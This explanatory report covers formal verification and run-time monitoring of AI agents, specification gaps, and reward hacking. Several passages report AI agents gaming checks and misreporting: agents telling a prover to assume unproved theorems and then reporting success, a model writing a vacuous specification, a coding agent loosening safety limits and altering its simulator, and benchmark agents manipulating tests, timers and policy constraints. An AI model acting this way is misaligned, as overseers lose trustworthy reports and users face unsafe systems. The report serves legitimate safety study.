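Dafny then translated the verified code into Python, which PocketFlow runs in. Language models wrote the formal specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked each part in under three seconds. This is encouraging because writing proofs by hand has long taken much of the effort in formal verification.

The three guarantees are narrow, however. The check behind the first one only compares text. The path /work/../private begins with /work but leads to a different folder, so the proof protects private files only if other software resolves such paths before the check. Under the second guarantee, an approved tool can still do harm, and if the list includes a tool that runs any command on the computer, the guarantee restricts the agent very little.

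The proof also assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the verified code. If a tool can open its own network connection, the proof doesn't cover what it sends. The trusted base includes this assumption, the rules, Dafny and its translator, and the code that converts the model's text into typed actions, but not the language model.

A second test, on an agent that retrieves documents, showed how a rule can be proved without checking anything. Dafny had to prove that every entry in a list of tool calls was on the approved list. When the language model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the list of tool calls empty because the agent recorded its document reads elsewhere. With no entries to check, the rule was automatically true, and Dafny accepted the proof. The specification also passed three additional tests of its quality.

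### Harms that no rule over actions can express

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if a program can decide it from the typed action, its effect at the system's boundary and the recorded state, without interpreting the model's language. Payment caps qualify, as do bans on deleting certain files or sending data to unapproved addresses. Truthfulness and the absence of deception or manipulation do not qualify.

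A rule can stop the refund agent from paying £900, but it can't reliably stop the agent from promising £900 in a message, because there are endless ways to phrase a promise. It also can't distinguish a £180 payment to a customer with a broken lamp from one to a customer who invented the story, because both payments have the same type, amount and effect on T(o).

The shop could make some of these harms checkable as actions by limiting the agent to approved message templates, so that a rule could exclude every promise of money. But the shop bought a language model so that customers could have a real conversation, and templates would remove much of that benefit. A second language model could judge each message instead, but the check would then rely on that model's judgement rather than on a proof about a small program.

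Even a perfect set of rules for an agent's actions would not cover its goal. If the developers' utility function omits something that matters, the agent can pursue the wrong goal using only permitted actions.

### Safe success

A proof that the agent never overpays does not show that it completes any tasks. Researchers therefore also measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language model agents. They found that monitoring actions at run time was the most mature way to enforce rules, but that blocking unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe success.

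*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor used 30 recorded runs of each task to estimate how often one kind of situation leads to another. During a new run, it calculated the probability that the robot would stay safe. If this fell below 90%, the monitor added a warning to the model's instructions. The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%.

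The share of completed tasks also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. At least 38% of the monitored runs therefore had neither an unsafe event nor a finished task. Dantas and colleagues give the completion rate as 80.4% in one passage, but that figure is the monitored rate as a percentage of the original rate. When the monitor stopped the robot instead of warning it, only 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but the robot completed 10.42% of tasks.

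This monitor is not proved to prevent harm, since the robot can ignore a warning. Its predictions could have a statistical guarantee, but Wang and colleagues calculate that the strongest version would require at least 530 recorded runs for household tasks, and they used only 30.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the less encouraging result. The study ran two fairly small language models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task three times with no checker, three times with a general checker and three times with a checker that had the company's policy in its instructions, for 2,970 runs in total. The checker was the same language model in a different role. If the checker rejected three proposals in a row, the software carried out the last one anyway, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

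In retail, the checker caught 94.1% of the forbidden actions proposed by the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. The table compares runs without a checker to runs where the checker had the policy.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, policy checker | Completed safely, policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
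| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5% in all of these settings, but reached 5.3% in one setting with the general checker. In most of the tasks that the larger model completed, the checker had missed a violation. After a rejection, both models usually failed to find a permitted way to finish.

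Even a checker that catches 94% of forbidden actions can leave many runs unsafe, because a single miss is enough. If an agent proposes ten forbidden actions in a run and the checker has an independent 94% chance of catching each, at least one gets through in about 46% of runs (1 − 0.94¹⁰). A proved check would catch every violation its rules cover.

Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the extra conversation and computing that checking requires. In their tests, agents with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. In their experiment, safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker, and adding one never lowered it, so the experiment doesn't show their listed finding that enforcement reduces safe success.

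Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research, and gave seven the lowest rating, Very Low, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The seven include their claims about the verifier tax and ProbGuard's early warnings.

In Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, a language model first writes a plan in a small formal language. Dafny checks the plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool. A run-time check then tests each proposed call against the same rules and the history so far. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan as a guide to what it can do instead.

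He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, and none broke a rule. Adding the checks to Claude Opus 4.6 raised safe success from 52% to 88% on airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% on retail tasks. On a set of longer computer tasks, safe success rose only from 11.6% to 18.6%, and the share of tasks completed, safely or not, fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. The checks also raised the average cost of an airline task from about $0.32 to $0.80.

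The clean record depended on the run-time check. When the researchers removed it but kept the verified plans, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 12 times on the airline tasks. An agent can stray from its plan, and Dafny could not always verify the whole plan.

The plans appear to help agents finish tasks, which is the other half of safe success. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar benefit from Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The poor results with τ-bench may therefore be due more to weak models and unreliable checkers than to an unavoidable drop in task success when actions are blocked.

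Soteria's perfect record is less surprising than its success rates, because the researchers counted violations with the same formal rules that the check enforced. They wrote those rules with a language model's help and reviewed them by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. When they audited the results, they still found rules that were missing or misstated the policy.

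## How can a system be unsafe when its proof is correct?

Soteria's agents never broke a formal rule, but an audit found that some rules were missing and others misstated the policy. Any proof can have this problem, because even a valid one depends on parts that are assumed to be correct. These parts are called the trusted base, which includes the specification and the proof checker.

Most of the evidence about how trusted bases fail comes from ordinary software, not from AI agents. It grew quickly in 2026, when language models began writing proofs about widely used programs in weeks instead of years.

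### An early warning from cryptography

Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) illustrates the problem mainly with encryption. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that any efficient way to break his encryption system would also provide an efficient way to factor very large numbers. Cryptographers believe that such factoring is impractical, so systems like Rabin's became known as "provably secure". But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so Rabin's proof doesn't guarantee that his system is secure.

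Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's definition of security did not cover such an attacker, so his proof was correct even though the system was open to attack. Security proofs also tend to leave out the power a computer draws and the radiation it gives off, which attackers can sometimes analyse to break the encryption.

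Proofs can be wrong, too. In 2007, cryptographers published a new kind of digital signature with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, other researchers showed an easy way to break it, and the four-page proof turned out to contain an error.

Muehlhauser concluded that people can never be completely certain that a specification captures everything they care about, or that a complex proof is free of errors. He expected specification to be much harder for advanced AI than for encryption, because defining "friendly" behaviour requires a lot of philosophy. He still valued proofs for their precision, and summarized MIRI's message about advanced AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work." He added that without a proof it definitely won't work, which is much harder to defend because a system can be safe even if nobody can find a proof.

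Errors in proofs have since become a smaller worry. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. However long the proof is, people need to read only the statement that it proves.

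### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Each test is a short program, called a fuzz harness, that passes the random input to the library. A harness comes with a simple definition of success, which is that it should not crash on any input.

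In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used these harnesses as specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 libraries.

OSS-Verify, the system described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), compiles a library and its harness into a single program, usually with extra checks that turn an invalid use of memory into a crash. It combines this program with formal models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, then automatically generates a theorem. The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, whatever the modelled operating system does. Claude writes a proof in the Rocq language, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.

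A typical no-crash proof by Claude is about 600,000 lines long. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and took a few weeks. By comparison, experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

Proof has a large advantage over fuzzing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs under 64 MB. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Some harnesses also check for more than crashes. If a harness compresses a file, decompresses it and stops with an error when the result differs from the original, the proof shows that the two always match.

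But in most other cases, a library that returns the wrong answer without crashing satisfies the theorem. The model also assumes that the program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version, so the proof gives no guarantee to anyone still using the original. Patching is useful, but it also creates a way to cheat, since a library that does nothing never crashes. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

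### Reading 40 bytes twice

Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. They illustrate this with an invented library with three functions, which open a stream of bytes, read from it and close it. The library stores the stream's size, *cap*, and the reader's current position, *pos*. When a program asks for *len* bytes, the library should first limit *len* to the number of bytes left, *cap − pos*. A faulty line limits it only to *cap*.

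The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. At that single read, *pos* is 0, so *cap − pos* equals *cap* and the faulty line gives the right result. The theorem is therefore true for every input up to 64 MB, and OSS-Verify can prove it.

Suppose another program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 of them. The position is now 40, and 24 bytes are left. The program then requests 40 more. Since 40 is less than 64, the faulty line leaves the request unchanged, and the library copies bytes 40 to 79. The last 16 lie beyond the end of the stream and could hold other data in the computer's memory, such as a password.

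The second program uses the library correctly, since reading in chunks is the normal way to use such a library. The proof is also correct, but it covers only one read from the start of a stream. People who see "verified" next to the library's name will probably assume that it covers much more.

Real libraries have the same gap as this artificial example. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs are public and found that the fuzz harness used an average of 22.1% of each library's functions. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%. These figures overstate coverage, because a harness may use a function in only one way, as the example does with reading.

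### Covering every legal sequence of calls

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with what they call a verification harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an action (open, read or close) and a number to go with it. Different inputs produce different sequences of actions, so a theorem about all inputs is also a theorem about all of those sequences.

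The harness can't allow every order of actions, though. If a program reads from a closed stream and crashes, the program is at fault, not the library. The harness therefore tracks whether a stream is open and skips any action that would break the library's rules.

AI agents write these harnesses. One agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation. Another writes the harness, and a third expresses the ordering rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "no read happens before the first open". The last step checks that the harness and the formal rules agree.

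For the faulty library, the new theorem is false, and the two reads of 40 bytes are a counterexample. For a corrected library, the proof needs an inductive invariant like the warehouse robot's, in this case *pos ≤ cap*. A correct read changes the position to

*pos* + min(*len*, *cap − pos*),

which is never more than *cap*. The faulty read changes it to *pos* + min(*len*, *cap*), which in the example is 40 + 40 = 80, although *cap* is 64.

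Across the 29 libraries, the new harnesses used 89.3% of the functions on average. Lim and colleagues have not proved any of the resulting theorems and released the harnesses as a challenge to others. The proofs will be harder because a sequence of calls can be any length and the library's state carries over from one call to the next. The researchers also tried the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing and found new bugs.

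A verification harness is a specification too, so it can be incomplete. The harness that Lim and colleagues print for their example sets the length of each read to the remainder of a number divided by 64, which is between 0 and 63. It therefore never attempts a 64-byte read, although the rules allow one and the old fuzz harness made them. It stores the size of a stream in one byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It also opens only one stream at a time, so a library that confused two open streams would pass, even though the paper counts using several at once as legal.

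These gaps are easy to fix, but noticing them requires careful reading. Missed bugs in encryption libraries could be among the most damaging, yet Lim and colleagues left out two widely used ones, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for them would be too large to review properly. They say an unreviewed harness may not serve as a trusted specification.

### The Signal proof

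A proof that a program won't crash is close to the weakest useful proof about it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind attempted something much stronger for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs of several security properties, including forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that conversations become secure again after such a theft.

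An agent wrote the specifications in the proof language Lean with human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it matched the approved specification. The proofs apply to the machine code that a processor runs and connect it to the security of the whole protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that nobody had done this before for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

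The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. Nobody has to read the proof, which is about 250 times as long as the trusted text. But people still have to check the trusted lines, which would fill a book of about 500 pages, and a mistake in one of them could undermine the guarantee.

The proof also covers only part of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a harness program for conversations between two people, not Signal's whole library. The proof therefore doesn't cover group chats, and it also doesn't cover harms unrelated to cryptography. For example, a thief who picks up an unlocked phone can read its messages without contradicting any of the theorems.

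### Defects that survived proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how defects can get past a proof during development. It describes security software that AI agents wrote from scratch in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that companies use for software that must not fail. SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 small theorems it checked about the code, but the software still contained defects.

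The clearest one was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. Both computers calculate their encryption keys by combining four values and applying a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random. The standard requires the order

K, H, X, session identifier,

but the agent's code used K, X, H, session identifier. GNATprove had proved that this part of the software was free of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. Hashing values in the wrong order causes no such error, so the proof went through. The opening exchange between the two computers also worked, because it depends only on H.

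The mistake appeared when the software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people, and the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense. A test between two copies of the agent's software would probably have passed, because both would have calculated the same wrong keys.

Another defect was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. It passed every proof and the official tests for that version. Only the official tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

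A proof that a program gives the right output also doesn't cover how long the program takes to run. If a calculation runs slightly faster for some secret keys than for others, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the calculation. Philipp checked for this with separate tools that measure or trace the running program, which gives evidence but not a proof.

The agents sometimes changed what had to be proved instead of proving it. On an early component, an agent that couldn't prove some of the theorems inserted a command telling GNATprove to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this. Agents later excluded whole sections of code from the proof. He couldn't ban that outright because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, has to be excluded, so a person had to review each case.

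People made similar mistakes long before AI wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that spread data or computation over several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

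In the refund agent, the equivalent connecting code turns the language model's text into a typed action and sends the payment request. The program that enforces the £200 cap may be correct, but if the payment system reads pence as pounds, a £150 refund becomes £15,000.

Companies also disagree about what they may call verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its formally verified code. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen published a response about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Whether a bug was inside the proved code or next to it matters much less to the people whose data is exposed than to the people who wrote the proof.

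### When the tools are wrong

Even with a good specification, safety depends on the software that checks the proof and runs the program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib that had a proof in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program uses memory beyond the space reserved for it. The error was in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run, which the theorem about zlib did not cover.

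The compiler for the programming language Rust is another example. Its automatic checks are supposed to guarantee that a program never uses invalid memory as long as the programmer avoids the keyword "unsafe". Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) described four ways of using language models to find bugs that rarely cause a visible failure. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that Claude tried to prove Rust's guarantee and found dozens of counterexamples. One of them, a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has freed it, exposed a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Claude also found over 100 flaws in the checker that Linux uses to decide which small programs may run inside its kernel.

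These checkers are large and complicated. A proof checker such as Lean's has a much smaller core, which makes a serious error less likely but not impossible.

Compilers can also introduce errors. Philipp's proofs are about the source code that the agents wrote, which an unverified compiler turns into machine code. If the compiler translates it incorrectly, the program can fail even though every theorem about the source code is true. OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code avoid this by proving theorems about the machine code itself. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the same approach for x86 processors and says it greatly reduces the trusted base, partly because nobody has to trust the compiler.

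Each proof covers only one compiled program. OSS-Verify's theorems are about RISC-V machine code, but x86 is far more common. Someone who runs one of the 123 libraries on an x86 laptop is running different machine code and has to trust that the compiler produced an equivalent program.

### Why writing the statement is now the bottleneck

Proofs have become much cheaper. Three of Philipp's components took a total of about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI fees. He estimates that the supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than doing the work by hand, but he bases this on a single comparison with a junior developer.

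Specifications have not improved as quickly because language models get less feedback on them. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof within minutes or hours and often indicates what went wrong, but it does not detect a wrong specification, which may even make the proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, therefore argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Lim and colleagues reached the same conclusion from OSS-Verify.

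*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a simple request can be ambiguous. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could remove every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and only the person who made it knows which is right.

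Lahiri writes a formal condition for the second reading, which requires that a number be in the result if and only if it appears exactly once in the original list. A program could satisfy this condition, which looks complete, and still add a duplicate. For example, the condition accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] because 1 appears exactly once in the original list and nothing limits how often it may appear in the result.

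Machine translation into formal languages is also unreliable. Dantas and colleagues report results for the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a developer describes what each action requires and changes. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English kept their meaning, though the figure may be very different for other benchmarks or formal languages. More generally, a translation can follow the grammar of a formal language and still mean the wrong thing, in which case a proof tool will accept it and prove the wrong theorem.

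### Checking a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, but the simplest way to find mistakes in it is to test it on examples. Lahiri recommends checking that a specification accepts results that people know are right, then changing those results and checking that it rejects the altered versions. A team can do this before writing any code.

The method has caught errors that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The correction is to require that an element is in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists.

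The shop could do the same for its refund agent. It might start with a run that it considers correct, in which a customer with a £300 order receives £150, and alter it in four ways:

- the agent pays £250 without approval;
- the agent pays £250 because the customer claims that a manager approved it;
- the agent pays £150 twice;
- the agent pays £150 and promises another £900 in writing.

The original rule, which limited each payment to £200, rejects two of the four altered runs. The cap per order rejects three. Neither rejects the run with the written promise, so the shop learns that it needs another safeguard for messages. The score depends on which alterations people think of. If the shop had never considered written promises, its cap would have rejected every altered run in the test.

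Asking people about cases where a request is ambiguous can also help. TiCoder generates several possible programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A shop manager who can't read a formal rule could still answer a question such as "May the agent pay £150 twice on one order?"

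Planting known bugs in code tests whether a specification is strong enough to exclude them. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind took two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. If the specification had been too weak, the altered code could have satisfied it. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and because both were already known, the test gives less information about new kinds of mistakes.

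Models of existing software need to be tested against that software. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to write Lean models of functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Before trying to prove anything, they ran each model and the original function on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A different agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026 it had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had produced 418 bug reports about CPython, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

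The reviewer's independence matters because someone who has misunderstood a requirement will usually repeat the misunderstanding. Philipp warns that when one agent writes both a program and its tests, one mistaken belief can shape both, and the tests will still pass. OpenSSH exposed the swapped values because its developers had worked from the same standard without seeing the agent's code. The order of work can also matter. In Moon and Varshney's experiment, the language model that wrote a specification containing nothing to check could see the agent's code. A shop could reduce this risk by having someone write the rules from its refund policy before looking at the program.

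## What happens when the utility function leaves something out?

A mistake in the specification of ordinary software causes harm only when someone happens to run into it. The library that miscounted the bytes left in a stream would work correctly until a program read from the same stream twice. A mistake in an agent's utility function is more dangerous because the agent tries many behaviours during training, and training reinforces those that score well, which tend to include harmful ones that the mistake rewards.

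The shop scores its refund agent on customer satisfaction minus refunds, which leaves out promises. The omission does no harm if the agent is a program that sends only fixed messages, because it never makes promises. But an agent trained on this score can raise its score by promising a customer £900 in writing, because the promise pleases the customer and no refund is paid during that conversation.

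Researchers usually call such a score a proxy reward, and call what people really want the true reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as any behaviour that increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

### Splitting 100 hours

Suppose an agent has 100 hours to improve a program. It spends s hours on speed and the remaining a = 100 − s hours on accuracy. The true utility is √s + √a, so the first hours spent on either goal help most, but the developers score the agent only on √s.

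| Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Score, √s | True utility, √s + √a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The incomplete score works well at first. When 20 hours are spent on speed, moving one more hour from accuracy to speed adds about 0.11 to the speed term and takes about 0.06 from the accuracy term. At 50 hours the gain and the loss are equal, and each move after that does more harm than good. The last hour adds only 0.05 to the speed term and takes 1 from the accuracy term. The incomplete score still rises with every move, so an agent that maximises it spends all 100 hours on speed and leaves the program worse than it was at the start.

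### When more optimisation must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this pattern is general under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the agent's score refers to only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

- more of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any attribute in the score raises the score;
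- resources are limited, so the agent eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another;
- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for the person;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall very low;
- the score never changes, and the agent keeps pushing it towards its highest possible value.

Then the person's utility ends up at or below any given level, however low, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any starting point and any optimisation method. The third condition is also necessary. Without it, an agent can push some incomplete score to its limit while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

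The third condition often holds because of diminishing returns, as in the example. The fourth condition fails in the example because accuracy can't receive less than zero hours, so the loss stops at a utility of 10. The theorem also doesn't predict how soon the harm begins, and an agent that stops early may never cause it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two solutions. One is to stop the agent from changing the attributes that its score omits, which would work but would require the designer to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to keep updating the score. With 20 hours on speed, another hour on speed is worth more than an hour on accuracy, so scoring speed alone is right for the moment. At 50 hours, people should change the score or stop the agent. Updating the score guarantees improvement only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for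 people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its score.

### What tests under weak optimisation miss

Suppose the developers test an early version of the agent that never manages to spend more than 50 hours on speed. Whenever the score rises in these tests, true utility rises too, so the score looks like an excellent measure. The developers then release a more capable version, which spends 100 hours on speed.

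Measuring true utility directly would help, but it isn't enough if the tests stop too soon. Even at 80 hours, the program is as good as it was at the start, so comparing it with the starting point would show no loss. A careful team might notice that true utility was growing more slowly, since the first 15 hours moved to speed add about 0.6 and the next 15 only about 0.2. In other cases there may be no such warning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

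Tests should therefore optimise the score at least as strongly as the agent will in use. Training for longer, using a more capable model, and letting the agent keep the best of many attempts all add optimisation. A team that changes any of these needs new tests, even if the score and the tasks stay the same.

### When can an agent not exploit a proxy?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether an incomplete score can ever be safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance.

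They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen adds at most 1 to the true reward, which is never enough to outweigh a difference in the proxy.

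This protection fails when chance affects which rooms get cleaned. For example, one robot always cleans only the bedroom, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, which ranks the first robot higher, even though their true rewards are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a robot may use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same is true if the robot is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible, or to policies that are nearly free of chance. But if the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others.

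The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies includes every small variation on at least one of its members. A neural network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent all those variations, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens when training can reach only the policies that one network can represent. For infinite policy sets that lack some of these variations, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and another where the proxy they try fails.

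The main objection, which Skalse and colleagues admit, is that the definition is too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is failing to reward an excellent plan that the agent would never have found. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and an agent optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the earlier example, if the base policy is to spend 20 hours on speed, the agent starts hacking only after 80 hours.

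Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train an agent in a controlled setting, then validating the agent before release. This is sensible, as long as the validation doesn't rely on the same reward.

### Could designers write down enough?

A team that finds a harmful omission can add it to the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a very capable agent, too many omissions will always remain. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its score falls with power cuts and rises with passed simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks after seeing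 them, but they could not forbid every possible trick in advance.

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe, fixed score must contain. In a simple version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. The bound is

(1/p) × D(v, f).

Here p is the chance that a given outcome is attainable, f is the fraction of outcomes that are safe, and v is the required probability of a safe result. D measures in bits how far v is from f. The factor 1/p appears because any particular safe outcome may be unattainable, so the score has to identify many alternatives.

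They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the score would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must be safe 90% of the time, then D is about 5.5 bits and the bound is about 5.5 million bits. That is 0.7 megabytes, smaller than many photo files. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or harder to attain.

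The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help estimate the value of any other, but people can usually judge new cases by comparing them with familiar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. That may be true for an agent that can make large changes to the world, but is much less clear for one that answers complaints.

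They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a score with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only gently. In the example with 100 hours, that means stopping near 50. The proof shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't locate it.

### Measured cases in language-model agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language-model agents with tools exploit flaws in their tasks. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, especially on harder versions of a task, tried to change its constraints to succeed.

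The result for DeepSeek is consistent with the theory. Its developers made R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning, and V3 itself exploited flaws in only 0.6% of cases. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive because it involves one family of models and one set of tasks. It also reports that METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, found agents that used visible tests, copied stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their speed. The survey warns against combining such results into a single rate, since each depends on what the agent could see and what the researchers counted.

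Claude Opus 4.5's results support that warning. It scored 0% on this benchmark, yet it found ways around the airline's ban on changing basic economy bookings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly found, across 21 text games with planted loopholes, that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, even when the loopholes were of the same type. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the refund agent will behave.

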